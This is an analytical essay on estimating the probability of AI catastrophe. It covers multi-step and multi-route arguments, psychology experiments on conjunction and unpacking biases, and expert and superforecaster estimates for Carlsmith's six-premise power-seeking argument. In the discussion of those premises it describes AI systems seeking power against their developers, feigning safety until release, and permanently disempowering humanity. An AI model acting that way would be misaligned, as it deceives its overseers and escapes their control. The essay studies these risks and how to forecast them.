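A small example shows how much failing to condition can matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and you give 50% credence to each of two views of the world. On the grim view, competition overwhelms caution, and each step has a probability of 0.95. On the reassuring view, engineers and governments usually catch problems, and each step has a probability of 0.35. Within each view, the steps are independent.

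The average probability of a single step is (0.95 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.65. Multiplying six of these averages gives 0.65⁶, or 7.5%.

That answer is wrong. If the grim view is true, the probability that all six steps happen is 0.95⁶ = 0.735. If the reassuring view is true, it is 0.35⁶ = 0.002. The two views are equally likely, so the probability of catastrophe is the average of these results, 36.8%, which is almost five times as high as the earlier answer.

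The difference arises because each step that happens is evidence for the grim view. Out of 1,000 futures, 500 are grim and 500 reassuring. The first step happens in 475 of the grim ones and 175 of the reassuring ones, so once it has happened, your credence in the grim view should be 475 / 650, or 73%. The second step then has a probability of 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.35, or about 79%. The later steps follow in the same way:

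| Step | Credence in the grim view beforehand | Probability of the step, given all earlier ones | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 78.8% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 87.8% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 92.1% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 39.0% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 94.6% | 36.8% |

By the chain rule, the probability of the whole chain is the product of the numbers in the third column, which is 36.8%. The person who got 7.5% used 65% for the sixth step without adjusting for the first five having come true.

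Some steps in the superintelligence argument plausibly become more likely if earlier steps hold. If developers have released a system whose goals differ from what they intended, they were probably in a hurry or testing badly, and either would make them less likely to correct the system in time.

For other steps, evidence that makes one more likely may make another less likely. If early systems misbehave in public, for example, that suggests their goals are hard to get right, but it also makes people more likely to take precautions. Suppose two steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one view, and 0.1 and 0.9 on another, and both views get equal weight. Multiplying the average probabilities gives 25%, but the correct answer is 9%. A product of averages can therefore be too high or too low, depending on facts about AI and institutions.

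### Long lists of routes

People who expect catastrophe often argue, as Muehlhauser did about the intelligence explosion, that many paths lead to the same place. For two routes the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction avoids double-counting futures in which both happen. Adding a route can raise the total but never lower it. With ten independent routes at 20% each, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, which mirrors the ten-step chain. A person who gives 20% to every route that comes to mind can make almost anything look nearly certain. This mistake is harder to catch than a bad chain, because people who say "there are many ways this could happen" seldom attach numbers.

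Routes can also fail together. If all ten depend on AI being able to improve itself quickly, and that has a probability of 20%, then the probability that at least one route succeeds cannot exceed 20%.

Yudkowsky himself argued from a list in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He gave three brief arguments for a sudden leap in AI ability and said that the leap could happen even if only one of them held. The first was that computers would start doing the research that makes computers faster. The second was that human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains but are far more powerful. The third was that humans have only four times a chimpanzee's brain volume, whereas an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much computing power. The last two both rely on the comparison with chimpanzees, so both are weaker if that comparison is misleading. One reader complained that he kept showing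 the leap was possible and implying it was inevitable. Another put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world below 1%, but added that even a 1% risk was serious.

Whether a prediction looks like a chain or a list can depend on which outcome one describes. Catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, while survival requires only one to hold. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that has four safeguards:

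- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People can detect and disable any system that would.

If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. Grossi points out that our best tools for overseeing AI may be AI, which helps only if that AI has the right goals. If half of the fourth safeguard's chance of success depends on the AI having the right goals, its chance of failing rises to 75% once alignment has failed, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 9.4%. If a further part of the fourth safeguard's chance of success depends on a successful ban, the probability rises to 10.4%. Adding one unlisted safeguard with a 50% chance of working would cut the original 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four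 would cut it to 0.39%.

The highest of these results is about 27 times the lowest, although no new evidence about AI was introduced between them. One objection to the upward revisions is that anyone who put oversight at 50% on the assumption that alignment had failed should already have allowed for the connection. But Yudkowsky thinks people forget to make this kind of allowance.

Someone who expects catastrophe can also describe survival as a long chain of conditions. If developers build ten dangerous systems, and each has a 95% chance of being kept under control, humanity has only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. Which description fits depends on whether a single success would remove the danger for good or each new system would bring it back.

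### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

Most people are unsure what probability to give each step, so the result depends heavily on which kind of average they report. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates asked them to assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence, then give probabilities for six steps adapted from an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control system would cause a catastrophe. When asked directly for the overall probability, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. Splitting the question into six steps therefore lowered the answer by only about a fifth, far less than Yudkowsky's warning might suggest.

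He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took a randomly chosen respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied them. About half of the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, that of three is the cube root, and so on.)

The numbers from the two-worldview example show why this figure is so much lower than 18.7%. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of six steps has a probability of 0.95 or 0.35. The most common result is three of each, which gives a product of 3.7%. That is the median and, in this case, also the geometric mean. Of the 64 possible sequences, one has six high values and gives 73.5%, and six have five high values and give 27%. These few large results pull the ordinary mean up to 7.5%. Low results can't pull it down in the same way, because they can't fall below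 zero. In Bates's illustration, four steps at 60% and one at 10% bring the product down to about 1%, and even a final step that is certain to happen can't raise it.

The mean is the right number for deciding what odds to accept. Suppose an ambulance takes a patient to one of two hospitals at random, and an operation kills 0.1% of patients in one and 10% in the other. The patient's chance of dying is the mean, just over 5%, although the geometric mean is 1%. For the same reason, the probability of catastrophe that follows from Bates's survey is the simple average of his simulations, perhaps 15% by his estimate, rather than his figure of 1.6%. He does not want readers to make too much of any single figure.

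Bates's main point is that the simulated results vary widely. Most are low, but in about 5% of them the risk is 50% or more. If the real risk is either very low or very high, finding out which would be valuable, and he recommends spending much more on that. He also thinks that most work to reduce the risk that was worth doing before his analysis is still worth doing, so his low estimate is not an argument against early research.

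The spread comes from disagreement between respondents, which may be a poor guide to how dangerous the world might turn out to be. The simulations also break up people's worldviews by combining one person's pessimism about alignment with another's confidence about control. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the coin-toss example, the mean is 7.5% when each of the six steps has its own toss, but 36.8% when one toss settles all six, as happens when a single worldview determines every step. He also assumes that people build only one such system, and accepts that his model is badly wrong if controlling one does not mean that they can control the next.

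### How far to trust a very small number

A critic with enough steps can reach a probability of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why nobody should take such a figure at face value. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The argument provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if it contains no serious mistake. The probability we want is:

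P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we allow only a one in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, we still give the catastrophe only a one in 1,000 chance. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

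Suppose a sceptic about superintelligence lists ten conditions for catastrophe and gives each a probability of 10%. Multiplying these gives a probability of one in ten billion. If there is also a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, perhaps because it misses a connection between steps or another route to catastrophe, and a 2% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total probability is about 0.1%. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so adding ten more conditions would barely change the total.

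Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten of every 1,000 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. It put the risk that the collider would create a hazardous form of matter and destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake, more than a million times the risk it reported. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been left to observe it. Their repaired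 version gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a reassuring argument does not mean that the danger is real.

For the same reason, the formula doesn't show that superintelligence is likely. Its weak point is P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult term to estimate. Anyone who sets it high by default can assign a substantial probability to any disaster. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that even dropping a pencil might then seem too dangerous, and replied that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. For superintelligence, estimating P(X|not A) means asking how probable catastrophe would seem if the sceptic had never made the argument, and that requires other evidence.

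The formula limits confident predictions of doom in the same way. If an argument implies a 99.9% probability of catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the probability is 20% if it is flawed, the overall probability is about 92%. The formula changes middling estimates less, unless the likely flaw biases them strongly in one direction, as the failure to condition did when it lowered the estimate from 36.8% to 7.5%.

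A very low probability is most credible when several independent arguments support it, because all of them would have to fail for the danger to be real. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole for not relying on a single argument. The study argued that such black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge in the way the danger required, and that if both of these arguments were wrong, the survival of dense stars still ruled out rapid destruction of the Earth. A sceptic about superintelligence who wants to defend a figure far below 1% needs several independent arguments too. Adding conditions to a single chain does not provide them, because each new condition is another place where the argument can go wrong.

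## Experiments on how people judge chained and divided events

In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warned that each detail added to a prediction can make it more plausible while making it less probable, and he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. He has also described the opposite error, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which dividing an event into steps makes it look too improbable. Psychologists have studied both tendencies since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about bank tellers, car engines and heart attacks.

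### Detailed stories

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect the rule that adding a condition can never make an event more probable. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, to 142 students. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought the students had judged how closely each option resembled Linda, and adding feminism increases the resemblance.

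Training in statistics helped, but medical expertise did not. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated both statements. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 103 hospital physicians to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. One case was a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, for whom shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

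The experiment closest to predictions about AI took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The effect was smaller when 245 students judged the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They gave 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

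At least one group of forecasters must have been wrong, but the figures aren't enough to determine which. The story of the invasion may have misled the second group, or the first group may have estimated too low because nobody had reminded it of a way relations could break down. The same ambiguity would arise if readers of a detailed story about an AI takeover gave it a higher probability than other people gave to a takeover of any kind.

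Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the higher conditional figure then raises their estimate for the pair. For example, a Soviet invasion of Poland might well have led to a diplomatic break, even if the invasion itself was improbable. This resembles what Nordmann called foreshortening the conditional. Someone who is rightly convinced that people would lose control of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals may become more confident in the whole scenario without asking how likely anyone is to build such a system.

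### Did people misunderstand the questions?

A student who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, re-examined four of the 1983 tasks and argued that an answer is a fallacy only if the person understood "bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out the misreading by changing the first statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they offered 60 students a choice of bets with a $10 prize, 56% chose the bet they were less likely to win. So misunderstanding might explain some of the original 85%, but probably not all of it. As Yudkowsky pointed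 out, this misreading can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question.

Gigerenzer (1991) went further and argued that most of the errors in this research do not violate probability theory. One reason to think so is that many people stop making them when asked about numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did so, and only 11% did among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so 85% is not an estimate of how often people reason like this in ordinary life.

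People who forecast catastrophe can apply these results by imagining 1,000 futures and asking in how many each condition holds. They still have to invent the counts, but the method makes it harder to give a long story a higher probability than one of its parts.

### Chains feel too likely and lists too unlikely

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged a series by the probability of its parts. They therefore overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

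Suppose nine out of ten marbles in a bag are red, and you put each marble back after drawing it. The chance of drawing seven reds in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If only one marble in ten is red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven draws is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. A coin toss is therefore slightly better than the first bet and slightly worse than the second. People whose estimates stay too close to the single-draw chances of 90% and 10% will wrongly prefer the first bet to the coin toss and the coin toss to the second bet.

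The same bias would make a ten-step story of catastrophe seem too likely to someone who judges it as a whole, and a catastrophe that can happen in ten different ways seem too unlikely. It could also lead people to underrate how well they are protected when only one of several safeguards has to hold. In two studies reported in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) found that people very commonly made a cruder mistake, judging "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events by itself, apparently because they averaged the two likelihoods.

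Tversky and Kahneman reported that people in earlier studies generally put the probability of two events both happening above the product of their own estimates for each. Bates's respondents also gave the whole catastrophe a higher probability than their answers for the six steps implied. This result fits both the view that people overrate whole stories and Yudkowsky's view that they underrate the steps. Bar-Hillel's experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the dispute about AI is mostly over the probabilities of the steps.

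### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had seven branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics were asked to imagine 100 such cars and divide them among the branches. A second group of mechanics saw the tree with three branches removed, and should have assigned all the cases from those branches to "all other problems".

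Across the experiments, people were quite insensitive to what Fischhoff and colleagues had left out. Suppose the three missing branches account for 40 of the 100 cases, and "all other problems" for another 5. Someone who sees the shorter tree should put 45 cases under "all other problems". Someone who puts only 15 there has assigned 30 cases to causes that did not produce them. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also investigated why people add too few cases to "all other problems". They tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, whether people are unsure what each branch covers, and whether people trust the tree to be complete.

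A reader who has just followed one six-step route to catastrophe will probably give too little weight to other routes, and a reader of a long list of dangers may give too little weight to safeguards the list leaves out. But Kaufman's first estimate for cryonics erred in the opposite direction, because he gave too much probability to unnamed failures.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. In the same way, an author who divides "the system has the wrong goals" into three kinds of failure, but leaves "people notice and stop it" as a single item, could make catastrophe seem more likely without offering any new evidence. But adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, changed people's answers only slightly, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a large effect from detail in general.

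### Unpacking

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

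Listing the ways an event could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose a reader gives "AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 4. The reader's probability of catastrophe is 1/(1+4), or 20%. If a list of routes to catastrophe doubles its support, the probability rises to 2/(2+4), or 33%. If the reader instead sees a list of safeguards that doubles the support for "no catastrophe", the probability falls to 1/(1+8), or 11%. With both lists, it is 2/(2+8), or 20% again.

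Physicians show this effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half had a list that named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered exactly the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

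In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The man could have only one of these outcomes, yet the four averages added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another group for his chance of dying there, the answers added up to 99%, so the physicians' excess was not simply due to people overrating whatever a researcher asks about.

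People may also take a question as a hint that the event it describes is likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each person what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of that person's telephone number. Nobody could take a random digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Listing specific possibilities can make an estimate better or worse. The list may have reminded the Stanford doctors of illnesses they had forgotten, in which case 69% was the better answer. In Tel Aviv, though, each of the four groups gave its outcome a higher probability than its frequency in published studies. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A forecaster who names five ways people might lose control of AI should therefore also name, in similar detail, ways they might keep control.

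### Does dividing a question make the answer more accurate?

Inconsistent answers show that somebody is wrong, but showing which method works better requires questions with known answers. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970. Half of them guessed directly. The others estimated parts of the problem, such as the population, the average family size and the share of families with a camera, and the researchers combined these estimates. Dividing the question gave significantly better answers in 9 of 13 comparisons and worse answers in one.

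Dividing a question improved guesses most where people knew least, but the answers could still be useless. One question asked how many handwritten postcards schools had sent to a radio station for a competition. In one group, the median direct guess was wrong by a factor of 831, and dividing the question reduced the error to a factor of 148.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) then found, in *Judgmental Decomposition*, that dividing a question can also make answers worse. They gave ten problems to 280 people. Dividing the question improved the typical answer to five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions. For the number of car accidents a year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. The other four problems had answers of about 4,000 or less, and division worsened the typical answer to three of them. Direct guesses at the number of Argentines who moved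 to the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 5, and divided ones by a factor of 47. People were as unsure about each part of that problem as about the total, so dividing it added more sources of error.

Errors compound when the estimates for each step are all too high or all too low. If the true probability of each of six steps is 50%, the chance of all six is 1.6%. Someone who puts each step at 60% gets 4.7%, and someone who puts each at 40% gets 0.4%. MacGregor also noted, in the review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, that multiplying estimates is especially risky when their errors are correlated. Errors about superintelligence probably are correlated, since a person who is too pessimistic about whether developers will be careful is likely to be too pessimistic about several steps.

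### From a laboratory task to a forecast over decades

In these experiments, people tended to overrate a vivid story when they judged it as a whole, and those who worked from a list of steps or routes tended to underrate whatever was missing from it. Each side therefore has a reason to distrust the other's method. But no experiment had people use both methods to estimate the probability of the same future event and then checked which estimates were closer. The studies of accuracy came nearest to doing this, but they tested estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong mentioned that dividing a question might also help with very small probabilities, such as the chance of dying of botulism, but they did not test this.

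The students could also draw on everyday knowledge for many of the parts, such as roughly how many people lived in the United States and how large a family was. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often people fail to correct a superintelligent system. Similarly, mechanics have seen most of the reasons a car won't start, and a researcher who removes a branch from a fault tree knows exactly what is missing. Nobody has a complete tree for superintelligence to compare with the shorter one.

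The experiments also differ from AI forecasting in how far ahead people looked and how long they had to think. The forecasters in Istanbul predicted events at most 18 months away, and Armstrong's students had about 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire. People who study AI risk can spend years on a question and hear objections from colleagues, which may correct their first impressions or harden them. So the threefold gap from Istanbul is no basis for dividing the probability of every detailed prediction about AI by three.

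The conjunction and unpacking experiments mostly test whether people's answers are consistent with each other, and consistent answers can still be wrong. The grim and the reassuring view of a six-step catastrophe both obey the rules of probability, but they lead to very different estimates.

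## Expert estimates of a six-step argument for AI catastrophe

The argument that Bates adapted for his survey is the best-documented attempt to assign probabilities to a chain of conditions for catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises and explained the probability he gave each one. Twelve reviewers later gave their own estimates, as did a group of superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. Their estimates show where people who have read the same argument disagree.

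### The six premises

Every premise has a deadline of 2070, and every probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. **Feasibility, 65%.** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry those plans out.
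2. **Incentives, 80%.** There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Damage, 65%.** Some deployed systems seek power in ways nobody intended and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment, 40%.** This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
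6. **Catastrophe, 95%.** That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could have had.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives 5.1%. The systems in the argument only have to beat people at some important tasks, so they need not be superintelligent.

Carlsmith did not defend his estimate for feasibility and invited readers to substitute their own. He spent most of his effort on the middle steps of the argument. For alignment difficulty, he asked only whether a system would avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, which is easier to achieve than good behaviour in every possible situation. He expected ordinary testing to expose many faults. A system might pretend to be safe until its developers released it, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour and was unsure how common it would be.

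He put disempowerment at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control. After a disaster on that scale, companies would recall products and governments would pass laws or sign treaties. Nuclear accidents helped shrink the nuclear industry in countries like the United States, and people have largely avoided human cloning. But this kind of correction could fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from early accidents. It could also fail if safe systems cost more or did less than risky ones, so that careful developers fell behind.

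### Carlsmith's doubts about his own figure

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't specify in the note which probabilities he had changed, but none of them needed to change much. Raising those of the first five premises from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46% would double the overall estimate.

He asked readers to hold all the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He knew of the errors that Yudkowsky describes, and he called the product of his probabilities a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity,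 without a strong commercial incentive. He thought such scenarios added only a percentage point or two.

To check whether the number of steps had affected the result, he wrote a version with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the result of the six-premise version. This is only weak reassurance, because he already knew the earlier result.

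He also worried that his scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", because he thought such visions generally turn out wrong. Another worry was that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review a draft, and twelve reviews are public. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest, at least 77%, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table also includes estimates from the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the philosopher David Wallace, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the AI writer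 Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. All figures are percentages.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
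| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares's six figures multiply to 69%, about three million times Thorstad's total. Most of that gap comes from two premises. Soares's figure is 900 times Thorstad's for alignment difficulty and 190 times Thorstad's for disempowerment. Together these account for a factor of 171,000, while the other four premises account for a factor of only 18. If Thorstad kept his other answers but used Carlsmith's 40% for each of these two, his total would rise to 0.7%.

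Thorstad wanted a positive argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and he doubted that people would lose power permanently. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner expected competing AI systems, better computer security and control over computing power to help people correct mistakes. Soares expected neither alignment nor correction to go well. He thought an intelligent enough system could design microscopic machines that spread into everyone's bloodstream before anybody noticed, so a final catastrophe might follow soon after the first serious accident.

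Disagreement among the less extreme reviewers is spread more evenly across the steps. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the overall probability at 2%, but Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070, while the engineer doubts that they will do great damage. People who agree on a forecast for different reasons can disagree sharply after the same news. If the systems became feasible tomorrow and nothing else changed, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

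News about feasibility matters less for most of the others. Setting the probability of feasibility to 100% raises Carlsmith's total from 5% to 8% and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.4%, and leaves Thorstad's negligible. Rapid progress in AI since 2021 can't settle a dispute that is mainly about alignment and recovery, though it might affect those premises indirectly by leaving people less time to prepare. Soares said his odds would be much better if AI of this kind arrived after 2070.

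Reviewers may have disagreed partly because they interpreted the questions differently. Open Philanthropy asked them, in a form titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*, for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims". Soares said he was using his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about instead of Carlsmith's definition. One anonymous computer scientist gave the catastrophe premise a probability far below 0.1%, which may mean they misread it.

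The reviewers are also too few, and too unusual, for their average to mean much. The median of the twelve totals is just under 3%. The mean is about 17%, but it falls to 6% without Soares and Kokotajlo, so it depends heavily on whom Open Philanthropy asked. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that he had filled in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. Shah's estimates are close to Carlsmith's 5%, but they may not be independent support for it, because people who see the same six questions may also share the habit of giving middling answers to each.

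Thorstad's figure is the only one in the table low enough for a funder of early research to treat the danger as negligible. It is also the hardest to defend, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave about very small numbers. If Thorstad allowed a 1% chance that Carlsmith's 5% was the better estimate, his total would rise to at least 0.05%, more than 2,000 times the figure he stated.

### The superforecasters' answers

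Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 with the company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. Twenty-one of them took part. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Their median answers were:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
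| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Direct estimate | none | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. But they were far more optimistic about what would happen once developers had strong reasons to build systems that are hard to align. From that point, their remaining figures give a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with 25% on Carlsmith's. They therefore disagree mainly about whether people would prevent or contain the damage, and Koçak and colleagues found the same division between optimists and pessimists.

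Part of the gap comes from an ethical disagreement. The superforecasters gave the catastrophe premise 40%, which implies that humanity's permanent loss of power would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a philosophical question, on which a good forecasting record counts for less. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

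When Good Judgment asked superforecasters for the probability that all six premises were true, the median answer was 1%, about five times the product of the medians for the individual premises. The median of the products can differ from the product of the medians even when everyone's answers are consistent, so this gap doesn't prove that dividing the question made the superforecasters too optimistic. Suppose three people judge an event with two steps. Anna gives the steps 20% and 90%, Ben gives them 90% and 20%, and Carla gives them 20% and 20%. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives only 4%.

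With different answers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median total. If Anna gives 90% and 10%, Ben 10% and 90%, and Carla 50% and 50%, the product of the medians is 25% and the median total is 9%. So the fivefold gap shows that no single consistent person could hold all of the superforecasters' median answers. It doesn't show that any individual superforecaster was inconsistent, or which number is closer to the truth. Anyone who quotes 0.2% or 1% should say which calculation it came from.

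A better test compares each person's product with the same person's direct estimate, and Good Judgment's survey included a question about this difference. One reviewer, Kokotajlo, gave six figures that multiply to 44%, but he put his overall probability at 65% and said he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because an overall estimate can include catastrophes in which one of the premises is false.

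The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. This doesn't contradict their 1% estimate, which did not assume AGI and covered only catastrophe by 2070 through Carlsmith's particular route. They gave AGI only a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Multiplying the two medians, with the same caution as before, gives a 2.4% chance that AGI exists by 2070 and causes such a catastrophe by 2200.

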